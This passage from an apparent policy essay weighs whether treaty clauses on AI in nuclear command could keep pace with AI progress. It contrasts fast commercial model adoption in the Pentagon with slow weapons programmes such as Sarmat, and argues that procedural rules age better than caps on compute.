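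Negotiators can also leave a dispute unresolved. In New START's preamble, the United States and Russia agreed that "current" missile defences did not undermine either side's forces, which allowed both governments to sign but left open the question of future defences. Each also issued its own non-binding statement on the subject. The ambiguity probably made the treaty possible in 2010, but Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, would make a similar compromise much harder to reach.

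### Whether AI changes too fast

Many people doubt that any of these clauses could keep up with AI. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt the technology slowly. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this much better for weapons and command systems than for office software.

AI is changing quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if agents could complete one-hour tasks when a treaty took effect, they could complete tasks of about 380 hours five years later.

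Weapons programmes move much more slowly. In August 2023, the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but by the deadline it reportedly had only hundreds. Russia planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018 but had none on duty in March 2026. Sarmat's problems concern rockets rather than software, but they show how long replacing a nuclear force's equipment can take, even when the government is in a hurry.

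Armed forces adopt commercial AI much faster. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a website that offers language models to about three million staff. The next month, a strategy memo called for giving them the newest models within 30 days of public release. An intelligence officer could therefore use a different model every few months, while the missiles and launch procedures stay the same for decades. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this has spread into nuclear forces. SIPRI describes the extent of AI in nuclear command systems as increasingly uncertain.

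The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that limit a model's capabilities. A rule that officers must see the original sensor data before they report an attack would apply equally to this year's software and to software from 2035, as would a ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons.

A fixed cap on training compute would become outdated much faster, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models under it every year. Negotiators would have to give a commission the power to lower the cap regularly without a new vote. New START's commission had no comparable power over warhead limits, and senators would probably be reluctant to grant such power over an industry as valuable as AI.
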